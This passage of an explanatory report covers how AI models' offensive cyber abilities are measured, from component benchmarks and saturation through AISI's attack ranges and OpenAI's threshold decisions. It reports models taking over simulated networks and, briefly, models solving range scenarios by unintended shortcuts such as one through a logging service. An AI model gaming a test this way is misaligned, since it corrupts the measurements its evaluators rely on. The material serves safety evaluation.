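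Irregular measured that rise by averaging the results of the best models available at each date, and the harnesses changed along with the models. It attributes the improvement to a mixture of better reasoning, training data and tools. The timing agrees with AISI's finding that models began to benefit from much larger budgets around November 2025.

The hard tasks also require more than one skill. Some require a model to combine several vulnerabilities or work out an undocumented protocol (a set of rules by which programs communicate). The tasks are still component tests because they are self-contained and have a defined solution.

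Later results differ sharply by skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% both on attacks against simulated networks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection by security tools, almost the same as the 51% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A single average over all the tasks would have hidden how little evasion had improved.

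### Why testers still use them

Component tests are good at showing where a model is weak, as the evasion result and ExploitBench illustrate. In ExploitBench, four of the nine models could trigger flaws but rarely got further, and four others usually stopped at the sandbox. The models that stalled had widely varying numbers of turns left, so Lee and Brumley think they lacked the necessary reasoning and would not have succeeded by continuing. A failed attack on a whole network rarely shows so specifically why the model failed.

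They also let testers compare models over several years, as long as the tasks and budgets stay the same. Most suites are affordable to repeat. In the joint work with AISI, Irregular's attempts cost from less than $1 on easy tasks to about $20 on most hard ones, although a few approached $100. Difficult tests of expensive models cost much more. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench averaged $204, so three runs on each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000.

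### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. The top score on Cybench, a public set of CTF challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Cheng and colleagues knew of no public exploit benchmark that was hard enough for it. ExploitBench appeared in May, with a best result of 18 complete exploits out of 41. By September, OpenAI was reporting a perfect score on it for GPT-6 Astra.

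AI is also outgrowing tests well beyond security. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

A saturated test still establishes a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model solves every expert task, that may be all a developer needs to know before adding safeguards. But the score does not show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test, so it cannot support a claim that the model falls short of a higher threshold.

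Small differences between scores near a test's maximum can also mislead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved all 22 medium and hard Atomic challenges at least once. Astra, which has the higher average score on every suite, solved 20 of 22. If both tests used the same challenges, the reversal is probably due to chance on a few evasion tasks. On Irregular's tests against real products, which are far from saturated, Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as Sol.

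### Contamination

Public tests are also vulnerable to contamination, which happens when published solutions end up in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer it couldn't have worked out, in which case its score overstates what it could do against an unfamiliar target. Cybench's maintainers have lowered some older models' results for this reason.

Several defences exist, but none is complete. Irregular keeps its tasks secret, which protects them but also prevents outsiders from inspecting them or repeating the tests. Another defence is to use only recent material. Anthropic's SCONE-bench tests whether models can steal simulated money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Its updated version uses 12 exploits that became public after every tested model's training data ended. This protection lasts only until developers train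 newer models.

Lee and Brumley used public flaws and made the grading resistant to copied answers, but they don't claim to have excluded memorisation in every case. Simple recall is an unlikely explanation for one exploit, in which Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and another specialist had privately considered and rejected as too complex. Nobody had published that technique for the flaw. This doesn't rule out recall for the other 17 exploits. OpenAI was worried enough about contamination to build a new internal version of ExploitBench after Astra's perfect score.

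### The hint inside every puzzle

Even when a puzzle is kept secret, its solver knows that a solution exists and that the designer considered it achievable. The system is small, so there are few places to look, and the tools supplied may suggest which technique to use. An agent can therefore keep trying after repeated failures, confident that the real target isn't somewhere else. An attacker facing a company's network has no such assurance and might spend a week on a server that has no useful flaw.

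Tests differ in how much help the model gets. ExploitBench identifies the flaw, while many CTF challenges reveal only that there is one. Neither requires the model to decide whether a target is worth attacking. Irregular has responded with FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use current commercial and open-source products, with no planted vulnerabilities and no path laid out to the objective.

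## How is a whole attack tested, and how far do models get?

A cyber range removes many of the hints that a puzzle gives, but AISI also had other reasons for designing its own ranges. According to Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), a talk by an AISI staff member, CTF challenges were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced AI systems, and they poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

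### How a range test runs

AISI's range tests follow roughly the same pattern each time:

1. Experts build a simulated network of machines and services. In the older ranges they also plant vulnerabilities that form a chain, so that each step opens the way to the next.
2. They decide where the agent starts and what it has to achieve, such as taking over the whole network.
3. They give the agent its tools, its goal and a token budget, then leave it to work without human help.
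4. They record how many steps of the chain the agent completes (its milestones) and whether it reaches the goal.
5. They repeat the test, usually between five and fifteen times.

AISI describes its ranges as tests of end-to-end attacks, but in the older ones the attacker starts with access to the network. They therefore leave out the work of getting in, which can be a bottleneck in a real attack.

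Testers also have to start every run from the same state. RAND saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier on a target, which saved it time and money. If testers failed to restore a range between runs, the second model's score would include some of the first model's work.

Until at least May 2026, AISI had two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Cooling Tower has been harder for models, despite having fewer steps.

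AISI estimated in an earlier study that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours, and in April 2026 it estimated 20 hours. By either estimate, it is longer than any task then in AISI's narrow suite.

### Seven models over eighteen months

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each generation got further than the one before it with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens per run, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8.

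None of the seven finished the range. The best single run reached 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. That is less than half of the expert time, because the ten remaining steps would take an average of 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the 22 reached.

On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps out of seven, and no run got past the third step. Earlier models had not reliably completed any steps.

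### What a larger token budget buys

AISI also varied how much text each model could read and write during a run. When it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, results improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The relationship was log-linear, which means that multiplying the budget by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of steps. In symbols, the average number of steps S that a model completes with T tokens is roughly:

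S = a + b × log₁₀(T)

The constants a and b differ between models, and b is the number of steps a model gains when its budget grows tenfold.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and, in AISI's April 2026 results, 16 steps at 100 million. For this model b is therefore about 6, and each doubling of the budget adds a little under two steps. As in the component tests, each doubling takes more tokens than the one before. The relationship cannot hold indefinitely, if only because the range has just 32 steps.

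The extra tokens are affordable. According to AISI figures in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token range test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.

AISI also points out that whoever runs the agent needs no particular technical skill to benefit from a larger budget, only the money to pay for it. This matters for capability thresholds because a developer that tests a model on a small budget could conclude that it stalls early in an attack, when a customer who spends ten times as much could get it considerably further. A range score therefore means little unless the tester also states the budget.

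Better models improved results more than larger token budgets did. Over the eighteen months of the study, the average result at a fixed token budget grew nearly sixfold, while a tenfold increase in tokens improved results by at most 59%.

### The first completed attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI gave it ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and it finished three. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected it to get further with more tokens.

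Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the parts of the range that simulate ordinary IT systems, so AISI did not treat the failure as proof that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model that Anthropic had saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten.

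| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The GPT-5.5 figure is from AISI's May results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier figure of two completions in ten.

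Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview really had a 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones on each attempt, the April version would have had about a one-in-four chance of finishing three times or fewer, and the May version would have had about the same chance of finishing six times or more. The rise from three completions to six could therefore be luck. The completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, because they are evidence of improvement from a separate test.

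AISI concludes from the two versions that a model's ability can jump notably without a new model release. A developer may keep improving a model after an outside institute has tested it, so the institute's results may describe a weaker version than the one customers eventually use.

The Last Ones soon left models little room to improve. By August 2026, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were coming close to completing the whole simulation.

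### What milestones show and what they hide

Until April 2026, every model would have scored zero on The Last Ones if it were graded pass-or-fail. The step counts showed that models were getting closer to a full attack well before any completed one, which helps a government that wants time to prepare. Milestones also show where a run ended. Without them, AISI could not have known that Mythos Preview's difficulty with Cooling Tower was in the IT sections.

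However, an average number of steps can be a poor description of a typical run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps over its ten runs in April. It completed all 32 and took over the network in three of those runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, a little past halfway.

The number of steps completed also doesn't measure harm. An attacker who wants to disable an entire network may gain nothing from a run that ends at step 22, while one who wants particular documents might have them long before step 32.

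The step count also leaves out how much detectable activity the agent produced. AISI's older ranges had no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so an agent could fail repeatedly at a step and still get full credit once it succeeded. A real security team might be much more likely to catch one agent than another with the same score. Step counts therefore show little about consistency, one of the three skills that OpenAI found behind past severe incidents.

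Finally, the designers can count an agent's progress through the 32 steps because they planned the sequence, but a real company's weaknesses do not come in a planned order. AISI removed the planned sequence from its next major test.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The network follows many standard defensive practices. Its designers used threat modelling (systematically working out who might attack a system and how), and experts reviewed its security.

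The main difference from The Last Ones is that nobody deliberately built an attack path into the network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit an attack path by itself in such a network. A model could succeed only by finding a weakness that the designers and reviewers had missed or failed to remove.

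AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra followed in the autumn, and GPT-6.2 Astra was unreleased when AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Headlines tended to cite that run, although the model's median time was nearly three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show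 how long human attackers would need.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than three in ten. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this range is probably higher than that. It also took little more than a third of the time its predecessor did, at about 40% of the cost.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy even though it had come close to completing The Last Ones, which has a weakly defended network and a prepared route through it. AISI does not rule out that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

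AISI was particularly struck by how the two Astra models worked, which it describes as "original and experimental security research". They treated the network as an open problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools as needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. That description shows all four skills in this subject: writing code, finding weaknesses that nobody had pointed out, operating tools, and working towards one goal for many hours. Earlier ranges tested some of this combination, but their planted routes made weaknesses much easier to find.

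When the results came out, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute has revised its forecasts upwards several times in 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

AISI also concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, because the models had devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. Others may set a stricter standard for "hardened". Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and saw no successful attacks on targets it considered fully hardened.

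### How the test conditions affect the result

**Safeguards.** AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This makes sense because a model that refuses to attack a network scores zero however skilled it is. But, as AISI states, the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards engaged, as they are for the public. Estimating the risk from a released model also requires knowing how well its safeguards work, which Zero Energy did not test.

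**Defenders.** The network had automated security controls, but no security team monitored it or responded to the agent. A real team might notice an intruder, disconnect the machines it controls and fix the weakness it used. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a team plenty of time to react if it noticed the agent. The test does not show whether either model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

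RAND argues that cyber evaluations need active defenders. AISI has been planning for them since at least April, when it announced future ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy's automated controls are a partial step towards active defence.

AISI set up the range incorrectly, so the models started with more access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker had already gained a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one.

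The mistake affects comparisons with the older ranges less, because The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also begin after the attacker has gained access. The mistake is also unlikely to explain the gap between the models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start as the others, it still failed every time.

**Size and realism.** Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would give an agent more to search through and more chances to get lost, but it would also contain more possible weaknesses, including employees an attacker could deceive. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger. AISI also kept internet access off, so the models could not look anything up during a run.

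AISI also cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The Last Ones has a known number of steps and an estimate of the time a human expert would need, but both are hard to measure for a network with no planned route. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on The Last Ones and failed Zero Energy, which shows that the new range is harder, but the results do not support a statement such as "twice as capable as in April".

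### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these caveats, AISI wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". When a model solves the range every time, the range, like any saturated test, sets only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI believes the two Astra models' capabilities probably extend beyond what it has published.

When a model fails, the result is also only a lower bound on its ability, because the model might get further with a bigger token budget, a better harness or clearer instructions. A tester can never try every combination of these.

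The floor applies only to what a model can do under the test's conditions. The model might do worse against a real company, where defenders and safeguards could lower its chances. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, so that it can measure breaking in separately from moving around inside. It also intends to test models from other developers, which it has not yet done on this range.

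## Why can a model pass the parts and fail the whole?

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, did well on component tests. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports average success rates of 86% for attacks on simulated networks, 72% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% for avoiding detection. Irregular also tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, but the model completed none of them.

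The model had ample resources, with web search and up to 1,000 tool calls per run. It often began a scenario well, for example by recognising a plausible way in. According to Irregular, it then failed to keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next, or to change course when an earlier assumption proved wrong.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports the same pattern for the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored about 80% on the network and exploitation tasks but completed no scenarios. Irregular calls this "the composition gap" and thinks the model knew the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt them over a long run. It also says a different harness might have produced a better result.

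### What CyScenarioBench contains

*CyScenarioBench* describes how Irregular's experts build each scenario from a real incident. They extract the decisions the attacker faced and arrange them as an attack tree, a map of possible routes to a goal that shows what each step requires. They then build a new simulated organisation around the tree. The organisation can include monitoring software that reacts to the intruder and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled. Irregular keeps the scenarios secret, as it does its Atomic Tasks.

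Irregular records how runs fail as well as how many succeed. Some models choose the wrong branch or follow a plan into a dead end. Others lose track of the task as the record of their work grows, or act on outdated information about the network. Irregular acknowledges that it can measure only coarsely how errors build up, which makes it harder to say why a particular model failed.

### The arithmetic of a chain

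Some gap between parts and whole would appear even if long attacks required no extra skill. Suppose an attack has n steps, the agent has the same chance p of completing each one, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the run. The chance of completing the whole chain is then pⁿ. For a 32-step attack, such as AISI's range The Last Ones, this gives:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
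|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest chain, H, that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, a model that is right 95% of the time can complete about 13 steps, compared with 34 at 98% and about 68 at 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the chain the model can complete. On a component test, the improvement from 98% to 99% could easily be mistaken for noise.

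The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex. If a scenario consisted of one typical task from each of Irregular's three categories, the model would complete it about 33% of the time (0.86 × 0.72 × 0.53). With three tasks from each category, the rate falls below 4%, and a tester who made only a few attempts would probably see no completions. The calculation shows that a model can score well on the parts and still score zero on the whole. It doesn't explain the model's actual result, because nobody outside Irregular knows how many steps the scenarios have or how hard each one is.

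### Why real chains behave differently

The formula can underestimate an agent's chance of completing a real attack. An agent can usually retry a failed step, and if each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 99% of the time. The agent may also find another route to the same goal, or notice a mistake later and fix it.

However, second attempts are rarely independent of the first. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) includes AISI's results on expert-level component tasks, where the older GPT-5.4 succeeded on 52.4% of single attempts. If it had that chance on every task, it would have solved nearly 98% of them within five independent attempts. It solved 71.4%, probably because the average combines tasks it can usually solve with tasks it almost never can, and retrying does little for the second group. If an attack has only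 one route, one step that the model almost never completes is enough to stop it.

Errors can also carry forward. An agent that misunderstands the network early may perform every later step competently and still fail because it is working on the wrong machine.

Sinha and colleagues studied this kind of problem with a task that needs no planning or specialist knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in that experiment was getting the total right less than half the time.

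Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and this happened in larger models too. The reasoning models they tested did not show this effect.

Adding numbers is very different from attacking a network, and Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex at a high reasoning setting, so the model may not have been prone to this effect. Its failure to abandon wrong assumptions looks more like poor judgement than copying its own mistakes.

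### At least once, or reliably?

The pass@k calculation applies to whole attacks too. OpenAI counts a scenario on its own cyber range as passed if one of 16 trials succeeds, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed most of the range by this rule. An agent with a 10% chance of completing a scenario has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts. At a 20% success rate, the chance of a pass is 97%, so the rule barely distinguishes a model that succeeds one time in five from one that nearly always succeeds.

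Whether that is a defect depends on the attacker. Suppose a criminal group sends agents against 16 similar companies, with a 10% chance of getting into each. The group has about an 81% chance of getting into at least one, and it may not care which. The same applies when an attacker can privately develop an exploit for widely used software, since one success may work against many targets.

A spy who wants documents from a particular ministry may get only one attempt before defenders close the route, so the chance of success is much closer to the 10%. Reliability also matters more for novice users, who may be unable to tell a failed run from a promising one.

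On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 28%. If Irregular ran every scenario the same number of times, Sol succeeded in about 44% of runs on the seven it solved and in none on the other four. Irregular concluded that the model was still unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from end to end.

### Similar on the parts, ahead on the whole

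Claude Mythos Preview showed the opposite pattern in April 2026. It completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which UC Today describes as broadly comparable to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. But it finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, while none of the other models finished it.

Compounding could explain much of this. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the range's 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If the steps were equally hard and every run ended at its first failure, those averages would imply per-step success rates of about 97.6% and 95.3%. A difference of about two percentage points would be very hard to detect on a small set of component tasks. The real steps vary in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative.

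The component tests may also have been too easy to separate the models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) makes this point about early comparisons with GPT-5.5, many of which used nearly saturated tests. AISI's harder tasks did separate some of the models. At expert level, Digital Watch reports scores of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The models that scored highest on these tasks, including GPT-5.5 at 71.4%, were the ones that could finish the range.

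This explanation fits exploit development less well. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview produced complete exploits for 18 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so for one. On CyScenarioBench, however, Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2%, while GPT-5.5 scored 26%. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that results from different developers are comparable. Mythos Preview was therefore far better at exploit development but only slightly better on these scenarios, presumably because something else limited both models.

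### Is long-horizon execution a separate skill?

On one view, that "something else" is a separate skill. Irregular calls it orchestration, meaning the ability to combine techniques, take in new information and keep to a strategy over a long operation. On the other view, a model becomes able to complete long attacks without any special skill, as it makes fewer mistakes on each step and has a larger budget for correcting those it still makes.

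Irregular's results for successive OpenAI models in 2026 contain evidence for both:

| Model | Network attacks | Vulnerabilities and exploits | Evasion | Scenarios solved at least once | Average scenario success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | 5 of 11 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 7 of 11 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
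| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

Small differences in the table mean little. When Irregular compared Sol with Astra, it scored Sol at 85% on vulnerabilities and exploits, six points lower than in its original assessment.

GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 looks largely like a gain in reliability. It solved only two more scenarios, but its average success rate was nearly three times as high. If each scenario again had an equal number of attempts, the success rate on scenarios each model solved at least once rose from about 20% to about 41%. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's better results on the company's own range to persistence at exploitation.

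AISI's seven-model study also supports this conclusion, because the same model got further through a range when it had more tokens, with no change in its underlying skills. According to The Decoder, AISI regards the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that is right, a skill specific to long attacks is unlikely to explain much of the improvement, although greater autonomy could itself include better planning.

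Astra's scenario failures are harder to explain by unreliability on the component tasks. It averaged 100% on network attacks and on vulnerabilities and exploits, but still failed about four scenario attempts in ten. Weak evasion cannot have been the main obstacle for most of the year, because scenario success rose from zero to 59% while evasion scores hardly moved. It might still be responsible for Astra's failures, since some scenarios contain monitoring. The component tasks may also be easier than the steps inside the scenarios, in which case a model could score 100% on the tasks and still be unreliable on the steps.

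The most direct 2026 evidence for a separate skill comes from Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which tested an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on self-contained tasks, but it solved no CyScenarioBench scenarios, where the other three did better. It often completed reconnaissance or an early exploit and then failed to carry that progress through the remaining steps. Irregular identifies the main gap as "sustained execution across long, dependent attack chains".

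But the same assessment describes GLM-5.2 as less reliable than those models overall, as the other view would predict. GLM-5.2 also got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, so its weakness on long attacks may depend on the kind of scenario. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges, also provides mixed evidence. It found that current systems struggle with long chains of actions after gaining entry, and that their results vary greatly from one run to the next.

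Irregular has since put both ideas into a single formula. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system that scores how difficult a scenario would be for a person, usually from 0 to 10. If the n steps have difficulties s₁ to sₙ, and planning and orchestration have a difficulty O, the total is:

O/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

The logarithm makes the hardest step count most, but each additional step adds something. Orchestration has a separate term because Irregular considers it a distinct ability, but dividing by five limits its contribution to two points.

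In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step exercise modelled on a Russian espionage group, the hardest step scores 3.4 for difficulty and the whole operation scores 5.4. Orchestration adds about 0.8 points and the accumulation of other steps adds about 1.2. The formula's cap is Irregular's best estimate and its scale describes difficulty for humans, so the formula can't establish what limits a model. Irregular argues that orchestration is a separate skill, but in this example it attributes more of the added difficulty to the other steps.

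"Long-horizon execution" may also be too broad a name for the remaining gap, because it covers both persistence and judgement. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for vulnerabilities in widely used, hardened software, in campaigns that lasted several days, with some supervision and redirection. The model kept working, tested its findings and produced credible leads, but it did not produce a complete exploit. OpenAI identified the main bottleneck as judgement about which leads deserved more effort and how to develop them. A test that records only whether the agent reached its goal cannot distinguish a lack of persistence from a lack of this judgement.

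The reliability view explains why whole-attack scores can rise quickly even when component scores have little room to improve. It explains less well why Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits did not carry over to CyScenarioBench, or why GLM-5.2 fell behind models of similar technical depth. Planning and judgement probably account for part of those gaps, but no published result shows how much.

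The dispute affects how much warning a developer can expect. If small gains compound, a model that completes no attacks may be followed by one that completes many, even if scores on the component tests change only modestly. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's scenarios in February 2026, and by the end of April GPT-5.5 had solved seven. If orchestration is a separate skill, testers have a better chance of seeing it develop, provided they measure planning and recovery directly instead of waiting for the first completed attack.

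## How are separate scores turned into one verdict?

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, even though it had completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but acted because the model had met all of its "canary thresholds". These are test scores at which the developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, though they do not prove that it has.

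Developers who run several tests need a way to combine the results, because the scores often conflict. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex is a good example, since the company published most of the scores and explained its reasoning.

### Three skills, three tests

OpenAI paired each of the three skills it had found behind past severe incidents with a test.

| Skill | Test | What the score means | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
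|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits | Professional CTF challenges | Chance of at least one success in 12 attempts (pass@12) | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench | Success rate on single attempts, averaged over three runs | 87% | 90% |
| Automating a whole attack | Cyber Range | Share of scenarios solved at least once in 16 attempts | 53% (8 of 15) | 80% (12 of 15) |

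**The CTF challenges** are public puzzles that an OpenAI security expert judged to need professional skill. Each requires at least two successive exploitation steps, and copying a textbook example won't solve it. The model gets a Linux computer with common security tools and makes 16 attempts, from which OpenAI calculates pass@12. On the usual formula, a challenge solved once in 16 attempts counts for 75% of full credit, and one solved twice counts for 95%. The score therefore measures the model's best work and is a poor guide to its reliability. OpenAI itself criticizes the puzzles for having pre-scripted solutions and testing technical skills in isolation. They leave out most of what a campaign involves, such as deceiving people and adapting to a defender.

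**CVE-Bench** is a public benchmark of 40 real flaws in open-source web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of them because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its systems. It told the model what to achieve but not where the flaw was, and withheld the application's source code, so the model had to probe from outside. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, which makes them suitable for testing how consistently a model succeeds at things it can normally do. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark is limited because web applications are only one kind of target. Flaws in operating systems generally matter more to attackers.

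**The Cyber Range** gives the model an abstract goal on a simulated network, and the model must plan, find weaknesses and combine them. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios, two of which were new and involved evading detection or attacking network infrastructure. In two scenarios it found an unintended shortcut through a logging service. After OpenAI closed the shortcuts, the model solved one as intended and failed the other. The range has no active defenders, and OpenAI points out that it also has fewer irrelevant details than a network people have worked on, which makes the best route easier to spot.

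### Being High and being treated as High

OpenAI describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High. As a precaution, it still treats a model that passes all three as High and applies the matching safeguards, even though none of its tests can confirm that the model is High.

A model has to meet every threshold. OpenAI doesn't average the scores, so an outstanding score on one test cannot make up for a narrow failure on another.

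OpenAI criticizes its own tests because the targets are simpler than real ones and no one actively defends them. These are good reasons to think passing the tests is not sufficient, but weaker reasons to think it is necessary. A model that was mediocre at attacking web applications but excellent at breaking operating systems could fail CVE-Bench and still might meet the part of OpenAI's definition about finding and exploiting important flaws. The case for requiring a model to pass all three tests rests on OpenAI's reading of past incidents, which human attackers carried out without this kind of AI help.

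### A difference of three attempts

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High using the same three tests. The model had OpenAI's best CTF results yet, which GPT-5.3-Codex later only matched, but its weakness was consistency. OpenAI wrote that its CVE-Bench result was strong but below the threshold, and argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with large-scale attacks.

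GPT-5.3-Codex then passed with 90%, compared with 87% for its predecessor. Three runs of 34 challenges make 102 attempts, so the gap is about three successful attempts. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much, and OpenAI calls the performances comparable. If the 87% is the result that fell short in December and OpenAI didn't move the threshold, the threshold is above 87% and no higher than 90%.

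The Cyber Range shows a much clearer improvement, but its percentages depend on which scenarios OpenAI includes. In December the range had 11 scenarios. GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight of them, or 73%, which was below the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 82%. OpenAI then added four scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed them all, so the same model's score dropped to 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten of the original 11, or 91%.

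The scores probably slightly understate GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex solved one scenario, Leaked Token, by a route OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI fixed the scenario before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, which failed it.

OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.2-Codex would have met the threshold for the range. It names only consistency as a shortfall. Going by its published reasoning, the consistency test contributed most to the difference between the two verdicts, even though it showed the smallest measurable change. The large improvement at whole attacks may not have been decisive.

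OpenAI wants to know whether a model can run operations consistently, but CVE-Bench measures how consistently it can find and exploit single flaws. The Cyber Range requires only one success in 16 attempts, so a model could meet all three thresholds while failing most of its attempts at a complete attack.

### Following the cost of an attack

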